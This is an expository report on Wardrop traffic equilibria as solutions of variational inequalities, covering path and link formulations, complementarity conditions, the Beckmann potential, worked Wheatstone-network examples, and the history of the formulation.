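# Wardrop equilibria as solutions of variational inequalities: existence, essential uniqueness and minimal-cost paths

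## What is a Wardrop equilibrium, and what is a variational inequality?

A Wardrop equilibrium is a division of traffic over the routes of a congested network in which nobody could shorten their journey by switching routes. It is named after John Glen Wardrop, a mathematician at Britain's Road Research Laboratory, who stated the condition in 1952. Transport planners use it to predict which roads drivers will choose, which helps them judge a new bridge or toll in advance. According to *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010), telecommunications researchers later applied it to packets travelling over data networks.

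A variational inequality is the problem of finding a point in a given set from which no permitted move is an improvement, when costs are held fixed at their values at that point. Mathematicians developed the theory in the 1960s for problems in mechanics. Around 1980, researchers showed that a traffic flow is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when it solves a certain variational inequality.

### From two roads to two principles

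The idea that drivers' choices make competing routes equally good is older than Wardrop. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics*, trace it to Kohl in 1841. The best-known early version is in the first edition of Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Two roads lead from A to D, one through B and one through C. Without intervention, drivers spread out until driving is equally troublesome on both. Yet moving a few carts from B to C might greatly relieve the drivers who stay on B and hardly bother those on C. In that case, a tax on road B would help.

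*Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant his two-road example to illustrate a mistaken claim about competitive industries with diminishing returns. Frank Knight criticized the example in 1924 and gave it its lasting form. In his version, trucks choose between a broad, badly surfaced road that never fills up and a good but narrow road that slows down as trucks crowd onto it, until it is no better than the broad one. Knight argued that a private owner of the narrow road would charge exactly the toll that divides traffic efficiently. Pigou dropped the example from the second edition of his book, and transport economists revived it only in the 1950s.

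Wardrop's 1952 paper contains two principles for how traffic might divide among routes. Under the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible. Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow later named the two patterns user-optimised and system-optimised. The user-optimised pattern arises when each driver chooses the quickest route for themselves. The system-optimised pattern needs a central controller, or charges that have the same effect, because it may send some travellers down a slower route than another one open to them. The term "Wardrop equilibrium", used without qualification, always means the user-optimised pattern.

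### The network and its flows

The model uses a directed network, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. The network may have many origin-destination (OD) pairs. Each pair k has a demand dₖ, the fixed amount of traffic per unit of time that must travel from its origin to its destination. Holding demand fixed is a simplification. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, justifies it on the grounds that the model covers a period short enough for flows to be roughly constant and long enough for passing fluctuations not to matter.

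A path is a chain of links from an origin to its destination that never visits a node twice. A finite network has finitely many such paths. A path flow is a vector f whose entry fₚ is the amount of traffic on path p. It is feasible if no entry is negative and, for every OD pair k, the entries for its paths add up to dₖ. F is the set of all feasible path flows.

Congestion, however, depends on how much traffic is on each stretch of road, whatever its origin. The link flow x has one entry xₐ for each link a, which is the sum of fₚ over all paths p that run through a. A table of zeros and ones, the link-path incidence matrix Δ, does the bookkeeping. It has a row for every link and a column for every path, with a 1 where the link lies on the path and a 0 elsewhere, so that

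x = Δf.

The set X consists of all link flows that feasible path flows produce. Several path flows can give the same link flow, because large networks have far more paths than links. The IMA article mentions practical networks with about ten thousand nodes and links and a billion paths in use. With so many paths, it makes sense to work with the link flow x wherever possible.

The rest of this report uses the fact that F and X are convex and compact. A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member. For example, if half the drivers of each OD pair follow one feasible pattern and half follow another, every demand is still met. For sets of this kind, compact means closed and bounded. F is bounded because no path can carry a negative flow or more than its OD pair's whole demand. It is closed because its conditions are equations and "at least" inequalities, which still hold in the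 limit of a sequence of feasible flows. X is also convex and compact, since multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves convexity and compactness.

Each link has a cost c, usually travel time, though planners often add tolls and distance to it. In the basic model the costs are separable: cₐ depends on xₐ alone, and it is continuous, never negative and never falls as traffic grows. A common choice is the formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, which with its usual settings makes the cost of a link

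cₐ(xₐ) = bₐ · (1 + 0.15 · (xₐ/Qₐ)⁴),

where bₐ is the cost on an empty road and Qₐ is its capacity. At capacity the journey takes 15% longer than on an empty road; at twice the capacity it takes 3.4 times as long. The cost C of a path is the sum of the costs of its links, or in matrix form C(f) = Δᵀc(Δf), where Δᵀ is Δ with rows and columns exchanged.

The definition can now be exact. A feasible path flow f is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for every OD pair and every path p of that pair with fₚ > 0,

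Cₚ(f) ≤ C_q(f) for every path q of the same pair.

All used paths of an OD pair therefore cost the same, and this common amount is the OD cost λ. Wardrop's wording was slightly stricter because it required unused routes to be slower than the used ones, while the modern definition allows an unused path to tie. The set of minimal-cost paths can thus be larger than the set of used paths. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023) need this distinction in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, where they follow an equilibrium as traffic grows. The same condition applies outside road networks. In *nonatomic congestion games*, as defined in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026), populations choose among sets of shared resources, and a network with its paths is one special case.

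### Travellers who weigh nothing

"Nonatomic" means that each traveller is negligible. Traffic behaves like a fluid: any amount of it can go down any path, and one person's change of route alters no link flow and no cost. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, make plain what this assumption removes. They compare the fluid with a game that has finitely many players, each of whom can split a load over several parallel roads. The natural solution there is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing plans alone. Such a player reckons the price of putting a little more on a road as

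c(X) + xᵢ · c′(X),

where X is now the total load on the road, xᵢ is the player's own share of it and c′ is the rate at which cost rises with load. The second term is the extra delay the player causes to the rest of the player's own traffic. A traveller of negligible size has no other traffic to delay, so only c(X) remains.

As the number of players grows and each becomes smaller, that second term fades, and the Nash equilibria should approach a Wardrop equilibrium. Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte proved this in 1985 for players who can split their loads. A single driver has to take one path, and *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) covers players who must put their whole weight on one path, which they may choose at random. If the number of players goes to infinity, the largest weight goes to zero and the total demand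 of each OD pair converges, then any limit of the Nash equilibrium flows is a Wardrop equilibrium, whichever equilibria the players reach along the way. The randomness disappears in the limit because the variance of the load on a link is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared weights, and this sum vanishes with the largest weight. In the paper's simplest case, n players of weight d/n each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads. The load on either road averages d/2, with a standard deviation of d/(2√n), which is 5% of total demand with a hundred players and 0.5% with ten thousand. It is harder to say how many players are enough in a more complicated network. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) warns that convergence may take a very large number of players, and that estimating the remaining distance requires further assumptions about the costs.

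The limit also depends on whether each driver's weight or probability of travelling shrinks as n grows. Cominetti and colleagues also consider drivers who each keep a full unit of weight but travel only with a small probability, d/n in the two-road case. The average load is again d/2, but the load stays random as n grows and approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of many rare, independent events. In general, the average loads in this limit form a Wardrop equilibrium for suitably adjusted costs. Traffic counts from a road in Dublin, taken on Thursday mornings over two years, look much like Poisson counts, so the fluid model describes the average traffic better than the traffic on a particular Thursday.

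### The variational inequality

Take a closed convex set K and a continuous map G that attaches to every point x of K a vector G(x) of the same dimension. The variational inequality is the problem of finding a point x∗ in K such that

G(x∗) · (y − x∗) ≥ 0 for every y in K.

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For traffic, K is the set X of feasible link flows and G is the link cost map c. Then c(x∗) · x∗ is the total cost to all travellers at the flow x∗, and c(x∗) · y is the total cost of the flow y if every link kept its cost at x∗. So the inequality means that no feasible flow has a lower total cost than x∗ at these fixed link costs. The costs would change if drivers rearranged themselves, but the condition uses only the costs at x∗.

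Nagurney (2009), in *Network Economics*, dates the study of variational inequalities from Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia's 1966 work on partial differential equations. Michael Smith expressed traffic equilibrium as an inequality in 1979, and Dafermos recognised it as a variational inequality in 1980. The formulation was attractive partly because it still describes equilibrium when the cost of one link depends on the traffic on others.

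The inner product of two arrows is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, zero at a right angle, and negative beyond that. If we draw G(x∗) as an arrow starting at x∗, and another arrow from x∗ to each other point of K, the inequality holds if none of these feasible directions makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with G(x∗). Equivalently, each makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with −G(x∗), the direction in which cost at current prices falls fastest. In a lecture Nagurney describes G(x∗) as "orthogonal" to K at x∗. The term is loose, since at a corner of K the angles may be well below 90 degrees.

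If x∗ lies in the interior of K, every direction is feasible, including −G(x∗), so the inequality can hold only if G(x∗) = 0. An ordinary system of equations is thus the special case in which K is the whole space. In traffic with fixed demands, any flow that leaves one path must join another, so X is a flat slice of a larger space and has no interior there. Link costs at equilibrium therefore need not be zero, and they seldom are.

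In one dimension K is an interval [a, b], G(x) is a number, and a solution takes one of three forms:

- a < x∗ < b and G(x∗) = 0;
- x∗ = a and G(a) ≥ 0;
- x∗ = b and G(b) ≤ 0.

If G is the derivative of some function, these are the familiar conditions for a minimum on an interval.

Suppose Knight's broad road always takes 20 minutes, and his narrow road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every hundred vehicles per hour. Let x be the flow on the narrow road and d the total flow, both in hundreds of vehicles per hour. Each vehicle that joins the narrow road leaves the broad one, so the inequality involves only the difference between the two times, G(x) = (10 + x) − 20 = x − 10, on the interval [0, d]. With d = 15 the solution is x∗ = 10, so a thousand vehicles per hour take the narrow road, five hundred take the broad one, and every trip takes 20 minutes. With d = 6, G is negative on the whole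 interval, so the solution is the endpoint x∗ = 6. All the traffic is then on the narrow road, which takes 16 minutes, and the broad road is empty. If roadworks raise the empty-road time of the narrow road to 25 minutes, G(x) becomes x + 5, which is positive on the whole interval, so x∗ = 0.

### The Wheatstone network

Two parallel roads are too simple for most of the theory, because no two paths share a link. The smallest network with the necessary overlap has the shape of an electrical circuit, the Wheatstone bridge. It is also the standard setting for Braess's paradox, in which an additional road makes everyone's journey longer. The network has an origin O, a destination D and two intermediate nodes, A and B. Link e1 runs from O to A, e2 from A to D, e3 from O to B, e4 from B to D, and e5 from A to B. One unit of traffic must get from O to D, so d = 1. The three paths are p1 through A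 only, p2 through B only, and p3 through A and then B, using e5.

| Link | Cost at link flow x | On p1 | On p2 | On p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e4 | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns are the incidence matrix Δ. Links e1 and e4 are quick when empty and slow down in proportion to their traffic; e2 and e3 take one unit of time however busy they are; the crossing is free. Since e1 carries f₁ + f₃ and e4 carries f₂ + f₃, the path costs are

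C₁ = f₁ + f₃ + 1

C₂ = f₂ + f₃ + 1

C₃ = f₁ + f₂ + 2f₃.

Verbree and Cherukuri give a general rule for link costs that are straight-line functions of flow. The coefficient of one path's flow in another path's cost is the sum of the slopes of the links the two paths share. Paths p1 and p2 share no links, so neither path's flow appears in the other's cost. Path p3 shares e1 with p1 and e4 with p2. It uses both links that can congest, so the coefficient of its flow in its own cost is 2.

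The feasible set F is a triangle whose corners are the flows that put everyone on a single path. If a third of the traffic takes each path, links e1 and e4 each carry two thirds of a unit, so p1 and p2 cost 5/3 each and the zigzag costs 4/3. This flow is not an equilibrium, because travellers on p1 and p2 would do better on the zigzag.

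## Why must every used path have minimal cost, and why is that a variational inequality?

We assume that drivers end up on minimal-cost paths. Any flow with this property solves a variational inequality, and the proof needs no further assumption about drivers.

### Why drivers leave dearer paths

When traffic divides equally over the three paths of the Wheatstone network, everyone on p1 and p2 has a reason to switch to the lower-cost zigzag. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, defended his first principle on these grounds, since he thought traffic would tend to settle into a state in which "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". He also admitted that drivers care about road condition and comfort, which he found hard to allow for. The IMA article adds that the model assumes all travellers use the same criterion and know the cost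 of every available route before they set out.

The argument compares current costs. One driver is too small to change them, but a group that switched together would. In *On the definition of traffic equilibrium*, Heydecker (1986) compared Wardrop's definition with the user-optimised definition and a new one, each based on a different mechanism of route choice. He established conditions on the costs under which Wardrop's definition agrees with each of the others, and discussed an example in which all three differ.

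With separable costs that never fall as traffic grows, it makes no difference whether drivers move singly or in groups. When a group moves from path p to path q, links on both paths keep their flow and links only on q gain some, so q costs at least as much as it did before the move. If q was no cheaper than p, the group therefore gains nothing. If q was cheaper, a small enough group would still gain by moving, because costs are continuous.

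The agreement can fail when a path's cost falls with use. Suppose one unit of travellers can either drive, at a constant cost of 1, or take a minibus that runs more often as more people ride it and costs 2 − 2x when x of them ride. If everyone drives, the empty minibus costs 2 and nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Wardrop equilibrium. But if three quarters of the travellers switched together, each of them would have a cost of 1/2.

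### The proof in path flows

The theorem concerns a feasible path flow f. It is a Wardrop equilibrium if and only if

C(f) · (g − f) ≥ 0 for every g in F.

Suppose first that f satisfies the inequality. Take any path p that carries traffic and any other path r of the same OD pair. Move an amount ε, no larger than fₚ, from p to r, and call the new flow g. It has no negative entries and still meets every demand, so it belongs to F. Since g differs from f in only two entries, the inequality shrinks to

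ε · Cᵣ(f) − ε · Cₚ(f) ≥ 0,

and dividing by ε gives Cᵣ(f) ≥ Cₚ(f). This works for every used path p and every alternative r, so f is a Wardrop equilibrium. The size of ε is irrelevant because the costs stay fixed at C(f).

Now suppose that f is a Wardrop equilibrium, let λₖ be the cost of OD pair k, and take any g in F. For every path p of pair k,

(Cₚ(f) − λₖ) · (gₚ − fₚ) ≥ 0.

If p is a used path, the first factor is zero. If p is unused, the first factor is at least zero because λₖ is the minimum, and the second is simply gₚ, which cannot be negative. Adding up over the paths of pair k gives

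Σ Cₚ(f) · (gₚ − fₚ) ≥ λₖ · (Σ gₚ − Σ fₚ) = λₖ · (dₖ − dₖ) = 0,

because g and f both meet the demand dₖ. Adding up over the OD pairs completes the proof.

*Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Nagurney, 2014) uses this path-by-path argument for a model in which demand responds to cost, so the two demands need not cancel and a term with λ remains. *Non-Atomic Routing Games* (Cominetti, 2020) instead compares total costs for a single OD pair. At the costs C(f), the flow g costs at least λd because no path costs less than λ, and f costs exactly λd because all its traffic is on paths that cost λ.

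Neither half of the proof assumes that costs are continuous, separable or increasing in traffic, or that a path's cost is the sum of its link costs. The proof does require that F allow traffic to shift between any two paths of the same pair, and that all flows in F meet the same demands. The theorem therefore applies to a wide range of cost functions, but it does not show that any flow satisfies the condition.

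With several OD pairs, each pair has its own minimum cost. Cominetti gives an example with two pairs, each with a demand of 1. Each pair has a private road and can also use a shared central road whose cost equals the traffic on it. The private road costs 2 for the first pair and 1.8 for the second. At equilibrium, the first pair sends all its traffic through the centre, and the second sends 0.8 through the centre and 0.2 along its private road. The central road therefore costs 1.8, so the first pair's private road stays empty and the second pair's two paths cost the same.

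### Two flows put to the test

Let the demand in the Wheatstone network rise to 3/2. If half a unit takes each path, then

C₁ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2,

C₂ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2,

C₃ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 2 · 1/2 = 2.

Every feasible flow g, including f, has total cost 2 · 3/2 = 3 at these path costs, so C(f) · (g − f) = 0 for every g and f satisfies the variational inequality.

If the zigzag is empty and the other two paths, p1 and p2, carry 3/4 each, then p1 and p2 cost 7/4 and the zigzag costs 3/2. At these costs, this flow has total cost 7/4 · 3/2 = 21/8, while putting everyone on the zigzag would give 3/2 · 3/2 = 18/8. The difference is −3/8, which is negative, so this flow does not satisfy the variational inequality.

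The inequality tests whether some traveller has a reason to switch at present costs, not whether the resulting flow would be better. If everyone took the zigzag, its cost would rise to 3. Each traveller's cost is also lower at the rejected flow than at equilibrium, 7/4 rather than 2.

The inequality needs to be checked for only finitely many flows g. With f fixed, C(f) · g is linear in g, so it attains its minimum at a corner of F, where each OD pair has its whole demand on one path. For the Wheatstone network that means three comparisons. Listing the corners would be impractical in a large network, but a shortest-path algorithm finds a minimal-cost path for each pair without listing the others.

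### From paths to links

The total cost of a flow comes out the same whether one adds it up path by path or link by link. Let x = Δf and y = Δg be the link flows that f and g produce. Since C(f) = Δᵀc(x),

C(f) · g = c(x) · Δg = c(x) · y,

and in particular C(f) · f = c(x) · x. Subtracting the second from the first gives C(f) · (g − f) = c(x) · (y − x). As g runs through F, y runs through all of X. So f is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when its link flow x satisfies

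c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X.

The path flow has dropped out. If x passes the test, every feasible path flow that produces x is an equilibrium.

The link version saves fewer unknowns than it seems to. Cominetti's network of Santiago has 7,636 links and about 29,000 OD pairs in the morning peak. The vector x has only 7,636 entries, but checking whether x belongs to X requires knowing where the traffic on each link comes from and where it is going. Keeping a separate flow on every link for every OD pair takes about 220 million variables, the size Cominetti gives for the problem.

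Correa and Stier-Moses describe the set of link flows by conservation of flow alone, which means that for each OD pair, as much traffic leaves a node as enters it, apart from traffic that starts or ends there. Every flow in X meets this condition. If the network has a directed cycle, a chain of links that leads back to its starting point, some flows outside X meet it too, because traffic could go round the cycle forever. Two-way streets make such cycles common in road networks.

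The additional flows barely affect the equilibria. Any link flow that conserves traffic is a flow in X plus some circulating traffic. Since costs are not negative, adding circulating traffic never lowers the total cost at fixed link costs, so a solution over X is still a solution over the larger set. Conversely, suppose a solution over the larger set has an amount θ going round a cycle. Removing it changes the total by −θ times the cost of the cycle. The variational inequality rules out a negative change, so the cycle must have zero cost. If every link takes some time to cross, no solution contains circulating traffic and the two sets give the same equilibria.

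The crossing e5 in the Wheatstone network has zero cost, so if we add a zero-cost link from B back to A, any amount of traffic can circulate between A and B in a solution over the larger set. This traffic is not part of any trip and causes no delay. The one real drawback of the larger set is that it is unbounded, so it lacks the compactness on which the usual proof of existence depends.

A formulation in links can also fail when drivers know only some of the paths. Aashtiani and Magnanti (1980), in *Equilibria on a Congested Transportation Network*, give each OD pair its own list of available paths and point out that a link formulation allows every path that can be built from the links on the list. Suppose a northern and a southern road lead from the origin to a town, and another northern and southern road lead from the town to the destination. Before the town, the northern road costs 1 and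 the southern road 2. After it, the northern road costs 2 and the southern road 1. Drivers know only the all-northern and all-southern routes, which both cost 3, so any division between them is an equilibrium. If X contains every link flow that satisfies conservation, it also includes flow on the route that starts north and continues south, which costs 2, so none of these equilibria satisfies the variational inequality. Defining X as the set of link flows that the available paths can produce avoids the problem.

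### Frozen costs, complementarity and the normal cone

A feasible link flow x∗ is an equilibrium exactly when it minimises total cost over all feasible link flows, with each link's cost fixed at its value in x∗. This is a linear programme, since the total cost is then a weighted sum of the link flows and the constraints are linear.

With frozen costs, path costs no longer depend on the flows, so the programme splits into a separate problem for each OD pair. Sending each pair's whole demand along a minimal-cost path gives the minimum total, Σ dₖλₖ. The gap, a standard measure of distance from equilibrium, is the amount by which the actual total exceeds this minimum. The IMA article interprets equilibrium as a state in which any reassignment of traffic at current costs would raise the total. That is slightly too strong, because moving traffic to another path of equal cost leaves the total unchanged.

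Finding an equilibrium is harder than solving one linear programme, because the costs held fixed in the programme must be those of the equilibrium flow, which is unknown. In the Wheatstone network, at the costs of the rejected flow (3/4, 3/4, 0), the solution of the linear programme puts all traffic on the zigzag. The zigzag then costs 3 and the other two paths 5/2 each, so solving again with these costs puts all traffic back on p1 and p2. If it divides equally between them, the flow is (3/4, 3/4, 0) again and the procedure cycles. Even knowing the equilibrium costs would not be enough to identify the equilibrium. When all three paths cost 2, every feasible flow solves the linear programme, but only one produces those costs.

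The minimal-cost condition also has a *complementarity* form, in which the OD costs λ are unknowns alongside the path flows. For every path p of every OD pair k,

fₚ ≥ 0, Cₚ(f) − λₖ ≥ 0, and fₚ · (Cₚ(f) − λₖ) = 0,

while the flows of each pair add up to its demand. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so a path either carries no traffic or costs exactly λₖ. These are also the optimality conditions of the frozen linear programme. In that programme λₖ is the price of the demand constraint, the amount by which one more unit of demand from pair k would raise the total.

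Aashtiani and Magnanti used this form because their model had no known equivalent optimisation problem. They let the cost of a path depend on the traffic on all the other paths, and the demand of an OD pair depend on the travel costs of all pairs. They wanted to reach a standard problem of mathematical programming, the nonlinear complementarity problem. Given a map H, this problem is to find a vector z with z ≥ 0, H(z) ≥ 0 and z · H(z) = 0. Here z consists of the path flows and the OD costs.

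The demand equation does not fit this pattern, because it is an equality with no product attached. Two conditions replace it. The traffic of each pair must be at least its demand, and any surplus multiplied by the pair's OD cost must be zero. A surplus is therefore possible only if the OD cost is zero, and then some path carries traffic at zero cost. If every path has a positive cost, this cannot happen, so the new conditions have the same solutions as the old. Without that assumption, the equivalence can fail.

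The third reading is geometric. The *normal cone* of the convex set X at a point x∗ in X consists of the vectors v that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every feasible direction, meaning v · (y − x∗) ≤ 0 for every y in X. The variational inequality holds exactly when −c(x∗) is in this cone.

For path flows, a vector v belongs to the normal cone of F at f if, within each OD pair, its entries are equal on all used paths and no larger on any unused path. Setting v = −C(f) gives Wardrop's condition that, within each OD pair, all used paths have the same cost and no unused path has a lower one.

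Inside the triangle of feasible flows in the Wheatstone network, all three paths carry traffic. The normal cone there is the line through (1, 1, 1), so all three costs must be equal. On the edge where f₃ = 0, the cone also includes vectors with a smaller third entry, so the zigzag may cost more than the other two paths. At the corner where everyone takes the zigzag, C₃ need only be no greater than C₁ and C₂.

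### Why "less than" has to become "at least as costly"

Most later authors, including Nagurney, the IMA article, and Aashtiani and Magnanti, quote Wardrop's strict wording, which allows no ties between used and unused paths, but write "less than or equal to" in their formulas. The change matters because no flow satisfies the strict version at some levels of demand, and the Wheatstone network has two such levels.

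| Demand | Equilibrium (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Cost of p1 and p2 | Cost of p3 | Used paths | Minimal-cost paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (0, 0, 1/2) | 3/2 | 1 | p3 | p3 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | p3 | p1, p2, p3 |
| 3/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 2 | 2 | p1, p2, p3 | p1, p2, p3 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | p1, p2 | p1, p2, p3 |
| 3 | (3/2, 3/2, 0) | 5/2 | 3 | p1, p2 | p1, p2 |

At demand 1, the case Cominetti also uses, all the traffic takes the zigzag at a cost of 2, and the two empty paths would also cost 2. No other flow can be an equilibrium. Path p1 can carry traffic only if it costs no more than the zigzag, and comparing the formulas for C₁ and C₃ shows that this requires f₂ + f₃ ≥ 1. But the total is 1, so f₂ + f₃ is less than 1 whenever f₁ is positive. The same argument rules out p2. The strict wording doesn't allow ties, so under it the network would have no equilibrium at demand 1, though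 it would have one at every demand just below or just above 1. At demand 2, the zigzag is empty and its cost ties with that of the used paths.

Wardrop's own formula for parallel routes has the same feature. He took the journey time on route i to be

tᵢ = bᵢ / (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ),

where qᵢ is the flow added to the route, bᵢ is the journey time before any is added, and pᵢ is a constant that depends on the road. If the routes in use all take a time t, then route i carries pᵢ · (1 − bᵢ/t), and a route with bᵢ greater than t stays empty. Suppose the first route has b = 10 minutes and p = 1,000 vehicles per hour, and the second has b = 20 minutes. With 500 vehicles per hour, the first route takes exactly 20 minutes, and so would the empty second one. One more vehicle, and the second route comes into use.

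In his two-pair example, Cominetti leaves the case where both demands rise to 2 as an exercise. All of the first pair's demand then goes through the centre, which costs 2, and all of the second pair's demand takes its private road, which costs 1.8. The first pair's private road is empty and also costs 2, so that pair's two paths tie in this case too.

The variational inequality allows an unused path to have the same cost as the used ones. Moving traffic to such a path, with path costs held fixed, changes the total cost by zero, and the inequality requires only that the change not be negative.

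Because a game can have several equilibria, Verbree and Cherukuri count a path as used if it carries traffic in at least one equilibrium, and as active if it has minimal cost in all of them. A used path may therefore be empty in some equilibria. In the Wheatstone network the equilibrium is unique at every demand, so it makes no difference whether a definition refers to one equilibrium or all of them, but the sets of used and active paths still differ at demands 1 and 2.

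### Who first stated the inequality?

The literature gives at least four answers to who discovered the variational inequality formulation. The IMA article credits Smith. Correa and Stier-Moses also name Smith, but cite Dafermos as well. *Stationary dynamic solutions in congested transportation networks* credits Dafermos in 1972. Cominetti attributes the whole theorem, including the inequalities in path flows and in link flows, to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten in 1956.

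Nagurney credits Smith with the inequality and Dafermos with recognizing it as a variational inequality. This attribution fits the evidence best, including the abstracts of the two papers. Smith's *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria* (1979) defines equilibrium in terms of link flows, and the definition is designed for towns where the delay at a junction depends on the traffic on the intersecting roads. Dafermos's *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities* (1980) uses the theory of variational inequalities to prove that an equilibrium exists, to design an algorithm for it and to estimate how fast the algorithm converges.

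In December 1980, Aashtiani and Magnanti described Dafermos's use of variational inequalities as recent, and listed her work on several classes of users among the attempts to extend the older optimisation approach. 1972 is therefore an unlikely date for her use of variational inequalities. They also report that Smith proved existence with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a general result about continuous maps, so he had the inequality but did not draw on the theory of variational inequalities.

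The 1969 paper by Dafermos and Sparrow is an earlier candidate. In *Network Economics*, Nagurney credits it with the terms "user-optimised" and "system-optimised" and with methods for computing both kinds of flow, but cites Smith and Dafermos for the variational inequality formulation.

In 1956, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed that, with separable costs, the equilibrium flows are those that minimise a certain function over X. The condition for a minimum is c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X, so their result already contains the variational inequality. It does not cover costs at a junction that depend on traffic from another road, the case for which Smith wrote his paper.

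## When is the equilibrium also the minimum of a single function?

The function in the 1956 result adds up, over all links, the area under the cost curve between zero and the current flow:

B(x) = Σₐ ∫₀^{xₐ} cₐ(s) ds.

Later authors call it the Beckmann function or Beckmann potential, after the economist Martin Beckmann. If costs are separable and continuous and never fall as traffic grows, a feasible link flow is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when it minimises B over X, even though no driver is trying to minimise B.

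In *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, Boyce (2013) dates the formulation to 1952–54. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had just published their conditions for an optimum under constraints, and Boyce believes this was the first time economists used them to formulate a new problem. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published the work as a RAND Corporation report, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), and as a book a year later. In their model, demand responds to travel cost. According to Boyce and colleagues, the book discusses fixed demand but does not formulate that case mathematically. Jorgensen did so in a 1963 master's thesis that does not cite the book.

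### From the inequality to the minimum

With separable costs, the derivative of B with respect to the flow on link a is cₐ(xₐ). The link costs are therefore the gradient of B, and the variational inequality means that the slope of B at equilibrium is nonnegative in every feasible direction.

Suppose that x minimises B over X, and let y be any other feasible flow. Because X is convex, it contains the line segment from x to y. B is at least B(x) everywhere on this segment, so its slope at x in the direction of y is at least zero. That slope is c(x) · (y − x), so x satisfies the variational inequality.

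Now suppose that x satisfies the variational inequality. For every link,

∫ₓₐ^{yₐ} cₐ(s) ds ≥ cₐ(xₐ) · (yₐ − xₐ).

If y puts more traffic on the link than x does, the cost over the added stretch is at least cₐ(xₐ), because costs never fall with traffic. If y puts less on it, the cost over the removed stretch is at most cₐ(xₐ), so the area lost is no more than cₐ(xₐ) times the traffic removed. Adding up over the links gives

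B(y) − B(x) ≥ c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0,

so no feasible flow has a lower value of B than x. The first of these inequalities is what it means for B to be convex: its graph never dips below its tangents.

Neither half of the proof mentions paths. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) accordingly uses the theorem for nonatomic congestion games in general.

B is continuous and X is nonempty and compact, so B attains its minimum on X. Any point where it does is an equilibrium, so an equilibrium exists. This argument uses only the first half of the proof, which does not assume that costs never fall. Separable continuous costs therefore always have an equilibrium, even if the costs of some links fall with use. Costs without a function like B need a different existence proof.

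### The multipliers are the OD costs

The Kuhn–Tucker conditions lead to the same result in terms of paths. Write B as a function of the path flows and attach a multiplier λₖ to the demand constraint of each OD pair k:

L(f, λ) = B(Δf) + Σₖ λₖ · (dₖ − Σₚ fₚ),

where the inner sum runs over the paths of pair k. One more unit of flow on path p adds one unit to every link of p, so the derivative of B with respect to fₚ is the sum of those links' costs, which is Cₚ(f). The derivative of L is Cₚ(f) − λₖ. At a minimum it must be zero if path p carries traffic, and it must be at least zero if p is empty, since the flow on p can then only rise. These are the complementarity conditions for an equilibrium, with λₖ as the OD cost.

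A multiplier also measures how fast the minimum value changes as the constraint changes. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) prove in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that the gradient of the minimum value with respect to the demands is the vector of OD costs.

If link costs are straight lines, cₐ(xₐ) = αₐxₐ + βₐ, the multipliers also give a way to check a proposed minimum. Choose a trial cost vₐ for each link, no lower than βₐ, and equal to βₐ if the link's cost is constant. Let πₖ be the cheapest path cost of pair k at these trial costs. Then

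Σₖ dₖπₖ − Σₐ (vₐ − βₐ)² / (2αₐ),

with the second sum over the links that can congest, never exceeds the minimum of B, and it equals the minimum when the trial costs are the equilibrium costs. Anjos and Neto (2026), in *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, use this to choose tolls that raise the most revenue. The difficulty is that every change of toll leads to a new equilibrium. A toll of τₐ simply adds τₐxₐ to the Beckmann function, and they can express the drivers' response by requiring B to equal its lower bound. The choice of tolls and the equilibrium then become one optimisation problem. On test networks with up to 74 nodes, their version in link flows solved more problems to proven optimality within half an hour than an earlier formulation, which solved none on the largest network.

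### The Wheatstone network at demand 3/2

Let z be the flow on the zigzag p3, with the remaining 3/2 − z divided equally between p1 and p2. Some minimizer of B has this form, because exchanging the flows on p1 and p2 leaves B unchanged and, since B is convex, averaging the original and exchanged flows does not increase B.

Links e1 and e4 each carry (3/2 + z)/2, and the area under a cost of x is x²/2. The two constant-cost links carry 3/2 − z between them, and the crossing is free. So

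B = (3/2 + z)²/4 + 3/2 − z.

Its derivative, (3/2 + z)/2 − 1, is the cost of the zigzag minus the cost of either of the other two paths. It is zero at z = 1/2, the equilibrium found earlier.

| Flow z on p3 | Beckmann function | Total travel cost | Cost of p1 and p2 | Cost of p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0625 | 2.625 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
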